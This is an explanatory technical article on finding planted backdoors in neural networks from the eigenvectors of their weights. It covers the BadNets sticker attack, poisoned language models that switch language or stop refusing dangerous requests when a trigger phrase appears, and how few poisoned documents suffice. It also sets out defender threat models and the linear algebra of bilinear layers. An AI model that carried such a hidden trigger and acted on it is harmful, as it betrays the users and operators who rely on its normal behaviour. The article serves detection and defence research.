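# Finding backdoors in neural networks from the eigenvectors of their weights

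## What is a backdoor, and what can be checked in a model's weights?

A backdoor in a neural network is behaviour that someone has planted in the model and that appears only when the input contains a particular pattern, called the trigger. On all other inputs, the model works as its users expect. Many researchers call backdoors "trojans". Training a large network is expensive, so companies and laboratories download trained models from public repositories or pay a contractor to train one. This exposes them to backdoors because they receive a file of numbers and cannot see how it was produced.

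A neural network represents its input as a vector (a list of numbers). Each layer multiplies the vector it receives by its own matrix of numbers, called weights, then applies some simple further operation and passes the result to the next layer. Training adjusts the weights until the outputs are right. Unless an attacker has also tampered with the network's architecture, the backdoor must be in the weights. A defender might therefore hope to find it through weight analysis, which means studying the matrices directly, without running the model or guessing the trigger. One form of weight analysis applies to layers that compute a quadratic function of their input, such as bilinear layers, and splits the matrix of that function into eigenvectors. Whether the eigenvectors would reveal a planted trigger depends on what a backdoor is, what the defender has access to, and what the eigenvectors of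 a weight matrix measure.

### A sticker and a phrase

The standard example of a backdoor is the classifier for American street signs in *BadNets* (Gu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg, 2017). An attacker copies some of the training photographs of stop signs, pastes a yellow square about the size of a Post-it note onto each copy, labels the copies as speed-limit signs and adds them to the training set. A network trained on this set classifies stop signs correctly unless they have a yellow sticker, in which case it classifies them as speed-limit signs.

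Yu, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *Lightweight and Fast Backdoor Model Detection*, put the definition into two equations. Let M be the backdoored model, x a clean image, y its correct label, t the label the attacker wants, and B the function that puts the trigger into an image. Then, for any clean image,

M(x) = y and M(B(x)) = t.

For a sticker, B(x) = x ⊙ (1 − m) + p ⊙ m, where p is the picture of the sticker, m is a mask that equals 1 where the sticker sits and 0 elsewhere, and ⊙ multiplies pixel by pixel. Besides patches, the taxonomy of attacks on machine learning from NIST (2025), the US standards agency, lists triggers that attackers blend into the training data and triggers that change with the input and so have no fixed p.

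Language models can have backdoors too. In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) study a model that writes in English until a certain phrase appears in its prompt, then switches to German. Switching languages is fairly harmless, but the same method can make a model comply with dangerous requests it would otherwise refuse.

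### How to measure an attack, and why testing misses it

The poison fraction is the share of the training data that the attacker has altered, but papers count it differently. Gu and colleagues add triggered copies of a fraction p of the training images, so p = 10% means that poisoned images make up about 9% of the enlarged set. Seddik and Seddik (2026), in *Why Backdooring Neural Networks is so Easy*, count the fraction within one of two equal classes, so the share of the whole set is half as large. For language models, the fraction can also mislead because the same number of poisoned documents is a smaller share of a larger training set. By the figures of Souly and colleagues, 250 poisoned documents are 0.0035% of the training text of a model with 600 million parameters and 0.00016% for one with 13 billion, though the attacker does the same work in both cases. The poison fraction doesn't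 apply when an attacker edits the weights of a finished model.

Clean accuracy is the share of untriggered inputs that the model gets right. The attack success rate is the share of triggered inputs that produce the planted behaviour. An attacker wants both to be high. For a model that writes text, "right" must be defined separately, and in the German example an untriggered reply counts as right if the model does not change language. The attack success rate also needs a baseline, because unpoisoned classifiers make mistakes too. In Seddik and Seddik's mathematical model, a trigger unrelated to the difference between the classes "succeeds" before any poisoning at a rate equal to the clean model's error rate on untriggered inputs, so a classifier with 95% clean accuracy starts with an attack success rate of 5%.

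Ordinary testing can miss a backdoor because it measures only clean accuracy, the model's accuracy on inputs without the trigger. A buyer tries the model on held-out examples and accepts it if the score is high enough, but a competent attacker will deliver a model that scores well on them. The buyer also can't rely on the poisoning to lower the score. Seddik and Seddik prove, for a single quadratic neuron fitted to two Gaussian clouds of points, that the change in clean accuracy has no term proportional to the poison fraction π; the first term that can appear is proportional to π². The poison shifts the classifier's margins for the two clean classes by opposite amounts, so to first order the gain in accuracy on one class cancels the loss on the other. Real networks are much more complicated, but the result shows why looking for a small drop in accuracy is a poor way to detect a backdoor.

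Searching for the trigger by trial and error fails because a vocabulary of 50,000 words allows 125 trillion three-word phrases. Trying a phrase close to the trigger may not reveal the backdoor either. Souly and colleagues measure "near-trigger accuracy", which is how often the model behaves normally when the input contains a phrase similar to the trigger, and a careful attacker wants this to be high.

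### What the defender has in hand

A detection result means little unless we know what the defender had access to. The minimum is the weights alone. In *Bilinear MLPs enable weight-based mechanistic interpretability*, Pearce, Dooms and colleagues (2024) eigendecompose bilinear layers using only the weights, after choosing which output to explain. DFBScanner, a detector by Yu and colleagues, uses only the final layer of the model. But it also relies on outside information, because it compares the model's anomaly scores with a distribution fixed beforehand for clean models.

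A defender may also have a reference model, which is a trusted earlier or clean version of the same network. If W_post is a matrix in the suspect model and W_base is the matching matrix in the reference, then ΔW = W_post − W_base contains only what the later training changed. In *Watch the Weights*, Zhong and Raghunathan (2025) decompose this difference, then run the model and check whether live inputs line up with the directions they found. Only the first half of their method is therefore weight analysis.

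Backdoors are much easier to find when the defender can subtract the weights of a clean reference model from those of the suspect model. Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues (2026), in *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence*, the final report of the US intelligence programme TrojAI, judge detection significantly easier when the suspect models all descend from one known source model. *Weight-Space Backdoors in Open-Weight LLMs* (2026) warns that a checksum from the same untrusted download path proves only that the file matches what the supplier sent, not that the reference is clean. It treats the defender without a reference as a separate case, in which its weight comparisons cannot be computed. A LoRA adapter, a small low-rank weight update that people distribute separately and add to a base model, needs no subtraction because the file already is the weight difference, ΔW.

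A defender who has both the weights and the training data can look for the poisoned examples as well as check whether the model has a backdoor. The method in *Spectral Signatures in Backdoor Attacks* (Tran, Li and Mądry, 2018) needs both, because it passes the training examples through the trained network and looks for outliers. It suits a company that trained its own model on data from outside, but someone who has downloaded only the weights cannot use it.

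Finally, the defender can train a classifier on a collection of other models, each labeled clean or backdoored. The classifiers in TrojAI worked this way. *Detecting Backdoored LoRAs from Weights Alone* (Puertolas Merenciano, Vasyagina and colleagues, 2026) calibrates its detector on 400 benign and 100 poisoned adapters for each base model. The detector doesn't need to run any adapter, but someone had to make the 100 poisoned ones, and the next attacker's backdoor may not resemble them. NIST names cost as the limitation of one such classifier, which requires thousands of specially trained models.

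This division does not cover clean test examples. *SoK* (2025), a survey of how researchers evaluate backdoor defences, assumes that every defender has some. Trigger inversion, which searches for an input pattern that produces the planted behaviour, often needs them, but weight analysis in the strict sense does not.

### Eigenvectors, quadratic forms and singular values

Multiplying a vector by a matrix usually changes both its length and its direction. An eigenvector of a square matrix is a nonzero vector that the matrix only stretches, shrinks or flips, and the scaling factor is its eigenvalue. For example, the matrix Q with rows (1, 2) and (2, 1) sends (1, 1) to (3, 3), so (1, 1) is an eigenvector with eigenvalue 3. It sends (1, −1) to (−1, 1), so (1, −1) is an eigenvector with eigenvalue −1. These eigenvectors are perpendicular because Q is symmetric, meaning it stays the same when its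 rows and columns swap places. By the spectral theorem, every real symmetric matrix has real eigenvalues and a full set of perpendicular eigenvectors. The list of a matrix's eigenvalues is called its spectrum.

A quadratic form uses a matrix to turn a vector into a single number, xᵀQx. With x = (x₁, x₂) and the Q above,

xᵀQx = x₁² + 4x₁x₂ + x₂².

The middle term makes this awkward to interpret, since the effect of x₁ depends on x₂. Eigenvectors remove it. Scale them to length 1, so that v₁ = (1, 1)/√2 and v₂ = (1, −1)/√2, and the same function becomes

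xᵀQx = 3(v₁ᵀx)² − (v₂ᵀx)².

For x = (2, 1) both formulas give 13. In the second, the part of the input along v₁ raises the result, the part along v₂ lowers it, and the two contributions add. Pearce and colleagues write the output of a bilinear layer in the same way, as a sum of terms λᵢ(vᵢᵀx)² with eigenvalues λᵢ. The hope for backdoor detection is that one of the vᵢ with a large λᵢ is the trigger.

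Weight matrices in ordinary networks are rarely symmetric and often not even square, so this does not apply to them directly. Singular values take the place of eigenvalues. One can write any real matrix W as UΣVᵀ, where the columns of U and of V are perpendicular vectors of length 1, and the diagonal of Σ holds non-negative numbers σ₁ ≥ σ₂ ≥ …, the singular values. In words, W takes the input vector vᵢ (a column of V), stretches it by σᵢ and turns it to point along uᵢ (a column of U). Now multiply W by its own transpose. Since UᵀU is the identity matrix,

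WᵀW = VΣᵀUᵀUΣVᵀ = V(ΣᵀΣ)Vᵀ.

That is the eigendecomposition of a symmetric matrix. The eigenvectors of WᵀW are the vᵢ, and its eigenvalues are the squared singular values σᵢ² (with zeros to fill up the list if W has more columns than rows). It follows that

‖Wx‖² = (Wx)ᵀ(Wx) = xᵀ(WᵀW)x = Σᵢ σᵢ²(vᵢᵀx)².

For any weight matrix in any network, the squared length of the output is a quadratic form of the input. Singular-value analysis of ordinary weights and eigendecomposition of bilinear layers therefore apply the same algebra to different quadratic forms.

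The form WᵀW loses information about signs and outputs. Let W be the matrix from before, with rows (1, 2) and (2, 1). Then WᵀW has rows (5, 4) and (4, 5) and eigenvalues 9 and 1, so the singular values of W are 3 and 1. W's eigenvalue of −1 corresponds to a singular value of 1, because singular values are lengths and cannot be negative. Applying any rotation R to the outputs also leaves the form unchanged, since (RW)ᵀ(RW) = WᵀW. The form therefore records how strongly each input direction drives the layer, but not which outputs it drives. A backdoor ties a particular pattern to a particular output, so a defender who works with singular values has to recover the output from the columns of U. The interaction matrix of a bilinear layer, which describes how pairs of inputs combine to produce one chosen output, keeps both the sign and the output.

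(Usage is loose here. Reese and colleagues call the singular values of weight matrices "eigenvalues", which does no harm as long as one remembers the square.)

### The spectrum of what?

"Spectral defence" can mean two different things. One is the method of Tran and colleagues, who take all n training examples with a given label and record the d numbers that each produces at some layer of the network. They then subtract the average and stack the results into an n × d matrix M. The top right singular vector of M is the top eigenvector of MᵀM, and hence of the covariance matrix of the representations. Poisoned examples tend to be outliers along this vector, and Tran and colleagues named this trace the spectral signature.

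The algebra is the same as above with M in place of W, but each row of M represents a training example rather than a set of weights. Computing M requires running the model on data, and M can contain the signature of triggered examples only if that data includes them. W can be read from the downloaded file even if nobody has found the trigger.

Puertolas Merenciano and colleagues cite Tran and colleagues for the idea that backdoors leave concentrated singular values, then look for that concentration in weights, where Tran and colleagues had not looked. Later in the paper, they correctly call this extension to weights a hypothesis.

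### Scoring a detector

Most detectors return a score and leave the user to choose the threshold above which a model is flagged. The usual summary of a detector's performance is the AUC, the probability that the detector scores a random backdoored model above a random clean one. Suppose two backdoored models score 0.9 and 0.4, and two clean ones score 0.6 and 0.1. The backdoored model scores higher in three of the four possible pairs, so the AUC is 0.75. Random guessing gives 0.5 and perfect separation gives 1. AUC stands for "area under the curve". The curve plots the share of backdoored models that the detector catches against the share of clean models that it wrongly flags, as the threshold varies.

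TrojAI first used a different measure, cross-entropy, which heavily penalises confident mistakes. According to Reese and colleagues, teams then spent much of their time adjusting their probabilities, and the programme moved to AUC, which depends only on the ranking. However, AUC can overstate a detector's usefulness when backdoors are rare. If ten of the 10,000 adapters in a repository are backdoored, a detector that scores each of the ten above 99% of the clean adapters has an AUC of at least 0.99, but catching all ten may still require checking about a hundred false alarms.

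## How do a layer's weights become a quadratic form?

A typical layer multiplies its input x by W, then applies a fixed nonlinear function σ, such as the ReLU, to each resulting number. The ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero. The output σ(Wx) is not a quadratic form, and σ makes it hard to work out the layer's behaviour from W. Sharkey (2023), in *A technical note on bilinear layers for interpretability*, describes the difficulty by writing a ReLU layer as m(x) ⊙ Wx, where m(x) is a list of ones and zeros that keeps each entry of Wx or sets it to zero. In general, finding m(x) requires running the input through the layer, which weight analysis tries to avoid.

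A bilinear layer has no such curve. It multiplies the input by two matrices, W and V, and then multiplies the two results together entry by entry:

g(x) = (Wx) ⊙ (Vx).

Wx now replaces the switches, and it is a linear function of the input. Sharkey credits early forms of this layer to Mnih and Hinton in 2007 and to Dauphin and colleagues in 2016. Sharkey's contribution, in the 2023 note, was the idea of using such layers to understand networks. Sharkey showed that the whole layer can be expressed with linear operations on a three-dimensional array of numbers, and suggested decomposing that array. Pearce and colleagues, including Sharkey, turned the suggestion into the eigenvector method.

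Most current language models use a similar layer, the gated linear unit, which computes (Wx) ⊙ σ(Vx) and multiplies the result by a third matrix P. Dropping σ gives a bilinear layer, which performs slightly worse. When Pearce and colleagues trained six-layer language models, the usual gated version needed 6% less data to reach the same loss, but the two performed almost equally well after equal training time. Still, the survey *Tensor Methods for Language Models* (2026) notes that gated layers remain the default in deployed models, and that the exact representation derived below does not exist for a layer with a nonlinear σ.

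### One hidden unit as a matrix

Each entry of g(x) is the output of one hidden unit. Let w be the unit's row of W and v its row of V, both written as column vectors. The unit computes (wᵀx)(vᵀx). Since wᵀx is a single number, it equals xᵀw, and so

(wᵀx)(vᵀx) = xᵀw vᵀx = xᵀ(wvᵀ)x.

This is a quadratic form. The unit multiplies each product xⱼxₖ by wⱼvₖ, the entry of wvᵀ in row j and column k.

If w = (1, 0) and v = (0, 1), then wᵀx = x₁ and vᵀx = x₂, so the unit computes x₁x₂. The matrix wvᵀ has rows (0, 1) and (0, 0). It is not symmetric, so the spectral theorem does not apply. Both eigenvalues are 0 and every eigenvector lies along (1, 0), so the eigenvectors are not useful here.

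But x₁x₂ and x₂x₁ are the same number, so only the sum of their coefficients matters, and one can split it equally between them. This is symmetrisation, and it works for any square matrix M. Write

M = ½(M + Mᵀ) + ½(M − Mᵀ).

The first part is symmetric. Call the second part A. It is antisymmetric, meaning that Aᵀ = −A. Because xᵀAx is a single number, transposing it changes nothing, so

xᵀAx = (xᵀAx)ᵀ = xᵀAᵀx = −xᵀAx.

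The antisymmetric part's contribution to the output equals its own negative, so it is zero for every input, and we can drop the antisymmetric part without approximation.

In the example, the symmetric part has rows (0, ½) and (½, 0). It sends (1, 1) to (½, ½) and (1, −1) to (−½, ½), so its eigenvalues are 0.5 and −0.5, with eigenvectors (1, 1)/√2 and (1, −1)/√2. The unit's output becomes a difference of two squares:

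x₁x₂ = ½((x₁ + x₂)/√2)² − ½((x₁ − x₂)/√2)².

For x = (3, 2) the right-hand side is 6.25 − 0.25 = 6, as it should be.

Dooms, Wiggins and colleagues (2026) observe in *Bilinear autoencoders find interpretable manifolds* that the symmetrised matrix ½(wvᵀ + vwᵀ) has rank at most 2, so every hidden unit, like this one, is a signed sum of at most two squares. The matrix's two eigenvalues are ½(wᵀv + ‖w‖‖v‖) and ½(wᵀv − ‖w‖‖v‖), and the corresponding eigenvectors point along the sum and difference of w/‖w‖ and v/‖v‖. The first eigenvalue is never negative and the second is never positive. If w and v point the same way, the second eigenvalue is zero and the unit computes a single square.

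Symmetrisation also removes differences between weights that don't affect the function. Swapping w and v, or multiplying w by ten and dividing v by ten, changes the stored weights but not the product (wᵀx)(vᵀx). *When Are Two Networks the Same?* (Nissen Gonzalez, Albuquerque and colleagues, 2026) uses a standard theorem to show that each quadratic function has exactly one symmetric matrix. Two bilinear layers therefore compute the same function exactly when their symmetrised matrices are equal for every output, even if their W and V differ.

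### Adding up the hidden units

A layer has many hidden units, and the matrix P combines them into the layer's outputs. The analyst first chooses an output direction u, which is a list of weights on those outputs. A weight of 1 on one output and 0 on the rest selects that output, while (1, −1) selects the difference between two outputs. If the bilinear layer of a classifier feeds a final "unembedding" matrix, the natural choice of u for a class is that class's row of the matrix.

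The output along u is uᵀP g(x), which is a weighted sum of the hidden units with weights c = Pᵀu. Each unit is a quadratic form, and a weighted sum of quadratic forms is a quadratic form whose matrix is the same weighted sum. If Sₐ is the symmetrised matrix of unit a, then

Q = Σₐ cₐSₐ, and the output along u is xᵀQx.

Q is the interaction matrix for u. For example, suppose one unit computes x₁x₂, a second computes x₁² and a third computes x₂², and u gives them weights 4, 1 and 1. The weighted sum of their symmetrised matrices is the Q from the previous section's example, with rows (1, 2) and (2, 1). The layer has three hidden units but Q has two eigenvectors, so the eigenvectors belong to the combined computation, and we shouldn't expect them to correspond one to one with units.

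The size of Q depends only on the number of inputs. In one of the language models that Pearce and colleagues trained, the layer has 512 inputs, 512 outputs and 2,048 hidden units, so Q is a 512 × 512 matrix of about 262,000 numbers. The interaction matrices for all 512 outputs together would hold 134 million numbers, compared with 3.1 million in W, V and P, so computing only the matrices that are needed saves time and memory.

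Because Q is symmetric, the spectral theorem supplies perpendicular eigenvectors vᵢ of length 1 with real eigenvalues λᵢ (v without a subscript is still a row of V). In terms of these,

Q = Σᵢ λᵢvᵢvᵢᵀ.

Put x on both sides of each term. Since xᵀvᵢ and vᵢᵀx are the same number,

xᵀQx = Σᵢ λᵢ(vᵢᵀx)².

This formula is central to the method and is exact for every input, including untested ones. Unlike the hidden units, its terms do not mix directions, so one can study each separately.

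The analyst can also shorten the sum by keeping only the k terms whose eigenvalues are furthest from zero. This gives the rank-k approximation to Q with the smallest total squared error in its entries. Choosing the terms requires no data, but the approximation isn't guaranteed to have the smallest error on the inputs the network actually receives, because those may lie mostly along some directions and rarely along others. *Weight-based Decomposition* (Pearce, Dooms and Rigg, 2024), an earlier workshop version of the method, sometimes ranks eigenvectors by their average contribution on real inputs instead. This favours patterns that look more like complete digits or garments, but the ranking then depends on data as well as the weights.

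An "embedding" matrix E usually turns the picture p into x = Ep before the bilinear layer receives it. Then vᵢᵀx = (Eᵀvᵢ)ᵀp, so we can display each eigenvector vᵢ as the image Eᵀvᵢ, which has one number for each pixel. These images need not be perpendicular to each other, even though the vᵢ are.

### What the signs mean

The sign of an eigenvector is arbitrary, because −vᵢ has the same eigenvalue as vᵢ and gives the same result after squaring. If an image of an eigenvector shows positive pixels in blue and negative ones in red, swapping the colours gives an equally correct image. The relative signs of the eigenvector's entries do matter. With the eigenvector (1, −1)/√2, the inputs (1, 0) and (0, 1) each give a squared dot product of ½, but (1, 1) gives 0 because the two parts cancel. Pearce and colleagues compare this to the logical operation XOR, "one or the other but not both". An input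 produces a large square if it matches either the blue regions or the red regions, but not if it matches both.

The eigenvalue's sign is not arbitrary, since it decides whether a term raises or lowers the output along u. It is tempting to treat the two kinds as separate evidence for and against an output, but they often do one job between them. When x₁ and x₂ can only be 0 or 1, their product x₁x₂ is an AND gate, which switches on only if both inputs are on:

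| Input (x₁, x₂) | Term with λ = 0.5 | Term with λ = −0.5 | Output |
|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 0) | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| (1, 0) | 0.25 | −0.25 | 0 |
| (0, 1) | 0.25 | −0.25 | 0 |
| (1, 1) | 1 | 0 | 1 |

x₁ has no effect on the output unless x₂ is also present. Seeing this requires both eigenvectors, because with only the positive one, x₁ would appear to raise the output a little by itself.

Dooms and colleagues show that, in the span of the eigenvectors with nonzero eigenvalues, the inputs that give one fixed output form an ellipsoid if these eigenvalues all have the same sign and a hyperboloid if their signs are mixed. They interpret a sum of two squares as a detector for "w₁ and w₂", and a difference as a detector for "w₁ and not w₂". But a sum of squares can also pass a threshold when the input is very strong along w₁ and absent along w₂, so it works as an AND only if the inputs have limited size.

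### Biases

The formula has an awkward consequence. Replacing x by −x leaves every square unchanged, so the layer can't distinguish an input from its negative. It also can't compute something as simple as x₁ on its own, because every term in a quadratic form has degree two. Biases, constants that the layer adds before multiplying, solve both problems. With biases b and c, a single hidden unit computes

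(wᵀx + b)(vᵀx + c) = (wᵀx)(vᵀx) + (cw + bv)ᵀx + bc.

In an ordinary layer, a bias shifts each number before the layer applies its activation function, but in a bilinear layer it adds both a linear term and a constant to the output.

Biases fit the same form if we append a 1 to the input, giving x′ = (x, 1), and append the biases to W and V as an extra column. The unit is then a bilinear unit without biases that acts on x′, and its interaction matrix has one extra row and column. The corner entry is the constant bc, and the other entries in the new row and column are half the linear coefficients.

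Suppose a unit computes x₁ by multiplying it by a bias of 1. With a single input, the enlarged matrix has rows (0, ½) and (½, 0). This is the same matrix as for x₁x₂, except that the second coordinate is now the constant. The eigenvectors are (1, 1)/√2 and (1, −1)/√2, and the output is ¼(x₁ + 1)² − ¼(x₁ − 1)² = x₁. So even a linear effect appears as two eigenvectors with opposite eigenvalues. The overall sign of each eigenvector is still arbitrary, but the sign of its first entry relative to its constant entry now distinguishes x₁ from −x₁.

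Pearce and colleagues left biases out of most of their models because this did not harm performance. They also found that models often learn quadratic patterns during training instead of using the constant input.

### When nobody knows which output to examine

Everything so far depends on choosing u. If there is no obvious choice, higher-order singular value decomposition can produce candidates. Sharkey proposed this in the 2023 note, and Pearce and colleagues use a simple version.

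Stack the interaction matrices for all the layer's outputs like cards in a deck. This is the three-dimensional array from Sharkey's note, with the symmetrisation and P already worked in, and Pearce and colleagues call it the bilinear tensor. If there are d inputs, each card has d² entries. Write each card out as one long row, so that the deck becomes an ordinary matrix with one row per output and d² columns. Then take its singular value decomposition:

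B = Σᵢ σᵢ u⁽ⁱ⁾(q⁽ⁱ⁾)ᵀ.

Each u⁽ⁱ⁾ is an output direction that the analyst did not have to supply. Each q⁽ⁱ⁾ is a list of d² numbers that can be reshaped into a d × d matrix. This matrix is symmetric because it is a combination of symmetric matrices. It equals the interaction matrix for u⁽ⁱ⁾ divided by σᵢ, so the final step is the same eigendecomposition as before.

For a layer with two outputs, x₁x₂ and −x₁x₂, the flattened matrix has rows (0, ½, ½, 0) and (0, −½, −½, 0). It has one nonzero singular value, 1, with u = (1, −1)/√2 and q = (0, 1, 1, 0)/√2, so only the difference between the two outputs matters. Reshaping q into a 2×2 matrix gives eigenvectors (1, 1)/√2 and (1, −1)/√2, the same two as for x₁x₂ alone.

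Pearce and colleagues tried this on a classifier for MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits. The top direction roughly separated digits with a prominent vertical line (1, 4 and 7) from those with a prominent horizontal one, chiefly 5. The second separated digits by the slant of their top stroke. They judged the results no easier to interpret than a separate decomposition for each digit, but expect the technique to become more useful, and to require more computation, as the number of outputs grows. A backdoor that depends on a few modest weights may rank low, because the singular value σᵢ measures the total size of the interactions along u⁽ⁱ⁾.

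### More than one layer

A single bilinear layer computes one quadratic form for each output, but a stack of them computes polynomials of higher degree. For example, if the first layer computes h₁ = x₁x₂ and h₂ = x₁², a hidden unit in the second layer can multiply these to get x₁³x₂, which has degree four. Each further layer doubles the degree, so L layers give degree 2ᴸ. Dooms, Gauderis and colleagues (2025) point out in *Compositionality Unlocks Deep Interpretable Models* that without biases, every term has exactly this degree. They consider this harmful because real problems often depend on simpler terms. Adding a constant input to each layer lets the network use any degree up to 2ᴸ.

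A matrix acting on x can't store the coefficient of x₁³x₂, which requires an array with four input axes instead of two. With 512 inputs, such an array has 512⁴ entries, about 69 billion, for each output, and with three layers the number rises to 512⁸, or nearly 5 × 10²¹. Nobody writes these arrays out. Nissen Gonzalez and colleagues explain that the full array, or tensor, factors into the small tensors of the individual layers, whose storage grows only in proportion to depth. Some calculations on the full tensor, such as the inner product that measures how similar two networks are, can proceed one layer at a time without constructing it.

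To get eigenvectors from a stack, one can apply the single-layer method repeatedly, from the output backwards. In the workshop paper, Pearce and colleagues first decompose the last layer for a chosen u. They then use each of its eigenvectors as an output direction for the layer before. For two layers, with h the output of the first,

output = Σᵢ λᵢ(vᵢᵀh)², where vᵢᵀh = Σⱼ μᵢⱼ(eᵢⱼᵀx)².

Here the eᵢⱼ are the first-layer eigenvectors that belong to vᵢ, and the μᵢⱼ are their eigenvalues. This describes the network exactly, as a tree. The sign of μᵢⱼ is meaningful only relative to the other eigenvalues for the same vᵢ, because reversing vᵢ, which is always allowed, reverses all of their signs. A negative μᵢⱼ therefore doesn't mean that eᵢⱼ lowers the final output.

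The tree also grows fast with depth. With L layers of d inputs each, every output has dᴸ first-layer eigenvectors. The workshop paper uses a width of 300 for most of its image models, which gives 90,000 eigenvectors per output with two layers and would give 27 million with three. Its two-layer digit classifier was manageable because the second layer typically had only one large positive and one large negative eigenvalue per digit. Pearce and colleagues do not expect the approach to work for very large models or for realistic ones with attention, the component that moves information between words.

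Dooms and colleagues instead look for the few directions at each layer that matter to the whole network. Their algorithm first works upwards from the input, rewriting each layer's tensor so that its output directions are perpendicular and of equal length, and passing the remaining factor to the next layer. It then works back down from the output. At each connection between layers, it calculates a Gram matrix, which plays the same role for the whole network as WᵀW does for a single matrix, and finds its eigenvectors. The algorithm can discard eigenvectors with small eigenvalues because they hardly affect the network's overall function. The running time is proportional to L·h⁴, where h is the layer width.

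In a three-layer classifier for photographs of house numbers, this let them remove about 70% of the internal dimensions without losing accuracy. An ordinary singular value decomposition of each layer alone missed almost all of this structure. By their measure, the four connections had an effective dimension of between 83 and 229 when they analysed the layers separately, and between 2 and 13 when they took the whole network into account. A layer's own weights can therefore look complicated even if the network uses very little of what the layer can compute.

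The same experiment shows a limit of the eigenvector method. To get images of digits from the three-layer model, Dooms and colleagues traced the last layer's eigenvectors back to the pixels as if the earlier layers were linear. This approximation was reasonable because about 90% of the norm of the first two layers' interaction matrices came from interactions with the constant input, which are linear. If the early layers relied more on products of non-constant inputs, the approximation would miss those effects.

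### What the method requires and what it leaves open

The eigenvectors depend on u, so a poorly chosen u makes them less useful. When Pearce and colleagues decomposed a small language model's output for the word "swim", the eigenvectors reflected grammar common to all verbs until the researchers subtracted the average direction of nine other verbs. With a classifier, a defender who doesn't know the attacker's target can try every class. The choice of u is less clear for a backdoor that makes a language model switch to German or stop refusing dangerous requests, because no single output word represents either behaviour.

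Choosing an output direction u is harder in the middle layers of a deep network, because their outputs have no labels. Pearce and colleagues take the directions for these layers from sparse autoencoders. These are separate networks that learn from a model's internal activity on a large body of data to write each internal vector as a sum of a few recurring directions. The eigendecomposition still uses only weights, but the choice of u now depends on data. If that data never contained the trigger, the autoencoder may have no direction for the behaviour the defender needs to examine.

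Even with a good u, an eigenvector may have more than one meaning. Because its term is squared, a single eigenvector can respond to two different patterns, one in its positive entries and one in its negative entries. In the workshop paper, an eigenvector for the digit 1 combined strokes of different slants. The paper also describes a thought experiment in which each digit occupies only one quadrant of the image. A single eigenvector would then probably contain a separate pattern for every quadrant, even though no input showed two of them together.

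One meaningful direction can also be spread over several eigenvectors, because the eigenvectors of Q must be perpendicular and meaningful directions need not be. Suppose a layer computes (aᵀx)² + (bᵀx)² with a = (1, 0) and b = (0.6, 0.8), which are not perpendicular. The interaction matrix Q then has eigenvalues 1.6 and 0.4, with eigenvectors along (2, 1) and (1, −2). These are the directions of a + b and a − b, not of a or b. If a were an ordinary feature and b a trigger, each eigenvector would mix the two.

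Making a and b perpendicular doesn't fully solve the problem. If b = (0, 1), both eigenvalues are 1 and every pair of perpendicular directions in the plane is a valid set of eigenvectors, so the pair the software returns is arbitrary. The eigenvectors are well defined only where the eigenvalues are clearly separated.

Pearce and colleagues expect this to be a problem mainly when many eigenvalues are large, and suggest using learned dictionaries of directions that need not be perpendicular. But these dictionaries are less stable than eigenvectors with well-separated eigenvalues. Dooms and colleagues compared bilinear autoencoders that differed only in a training penalty. The individual dictionary entries agreed by only 15–50%, although the spaces they spanned agreed by more than 90% when the penalties were similar.

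## Why would a planted trigger appear as an eigenvector?

Eigenvectors of an interaction matrix can reveal a trigger only if training puts the trigger into the quadratic part of the model. Seddik and Seddik give a reason to expect that it does. They study a single quadratic neuron whose accuracy on clean data barely changes when the training data is poisoned. The neuron is simple enough to solve exactly, so we can follow the trigger from the training data into the weights.

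The neuron computes

f(x) = wᵀx + (β/2)(uᵀx)² + c

and assigns x to the positive class if the result is above zero. Here u is a direction in the input space, not an output direction as in the previous section. The number β, called the curvature, sets how strongly the output depends on the square of the input's component along u. The quadratic part is xᵀQx with Q = (β/2)uuᵀ. This matrix has rank one, meaning that it has a single nonzero eigenvalue, and the eigenvector points along u.

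The clean training data are two Gaussian clouds, centred at μ for the positive class and −μ for the negative class. Both have the covariance matrix Σ, which describes how much the points vary in each direction. The attacker takes a fraction π of the positive class, adds αv to each point and relabels it as negative. The unit vector v is the trigger and α is its strength. This creates a small poisoned cloud centred at μ + αv. For a given u, least squares then determines w, β and c.

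### Where the curvature comes from

Without poison, β is exactly zero for any u. The two clean clouds are mirror images of each other, so (uᵀx)² has the same distribution in both and doesn't help predict the class. The poisoned cloud breaks this symmetry because its points lie far out along v and all have the negative label. If u overlaps with v, a large (uᵀx)² becomes evidence for the negative class, and least squares makes β negative. To first order in π, β contains the overlap uᵀv as a factor, and β stays at exactly zero if the overlap is zero. A random u also leaves β close to zero in high dimensions, because its average squared overlap with the trigger shrinks in proportion to 1/d, where d is the number of inputs.

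Doubling u and dividing β by four leaves the neuron unchanged, so Seddik and Seddik fix the length of u by requiring uᵀΣu = 1. Under this condition, the direction that overlaps most with the trigger is u ∝ Σ⁻¹v. For that direction, and for a trigger unrelated to the difference between the classes (μᵀΣ⁻¹v = 0), they find

β ≈ −π(1 + 2S²)A² / (2(1 + S²)).

S = √(μᵀΣ⁻¹μ) is the distance from each class centre to the midpoint between the two centres, in units of the noise. A = αT, with T = √(vᵀΣ⁻¹v), is the distance the trigger moves a point, in the same units. If S = 1.5, which gives a clean accuracy of 93%, π = 0.01 and A = 2, then β ≈ −0.01 × 5.5 × 4 / 6.5 ≈ −0.034, compared with about −0.030 for the exact solution.

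Seddik and Seddik's exact formulas give this attack a success rate of only about 10%, compared with 7% before any poisoning. Raising A to 10 brings the success rate to about 94%, but β is again about −0.030. In between, β reaches about −0.07 near A = 4.5, and then its magnitude falls roughly as 1/A², because least squares only has to bring the output for triggered points close to −1, and a smaller β does this when those points lie further out. The size of β is therefore a poor indicator of whether the attack works.

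### The eigenvector is not a picture of the trigger

Seddik and Seddik call Σ⁻¹v the whitened trigger. It differs from v because Σ⁻¹ gives more weight to directions in which ordinary images vary less, just as an engineer looking for a known signal relies most on the channels with the least noise. Suppose a trigger brightens two pixels equally, so that v = (1, 1)/√2, but in ordinary images the first pixel has variance 9 and the second has variance 1. If the pixels vary independently, Σ⁻¹v points along (1, 9), so an image of the eigenvector would show mostly the second pixel.

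Correlations between pixels distort the trigger further. Neighbouring pixels usually have similar brightness. If two pixels each have variance 1 and their correlation is 0.8, a trigger on the first alone, v = (1, 0), gives a whitened trigger u along (1, −0.8). The neuron subtracts the brightness predicted from the neighbour, so a pixel outside the sticker gets a large negative weight. A defender who knew the covariance Σ could undo the distortion by multiplying u by Σ, which gives a vector along v. But estimating Σ takes data, which weight analysis in the strict sense doesn't have.

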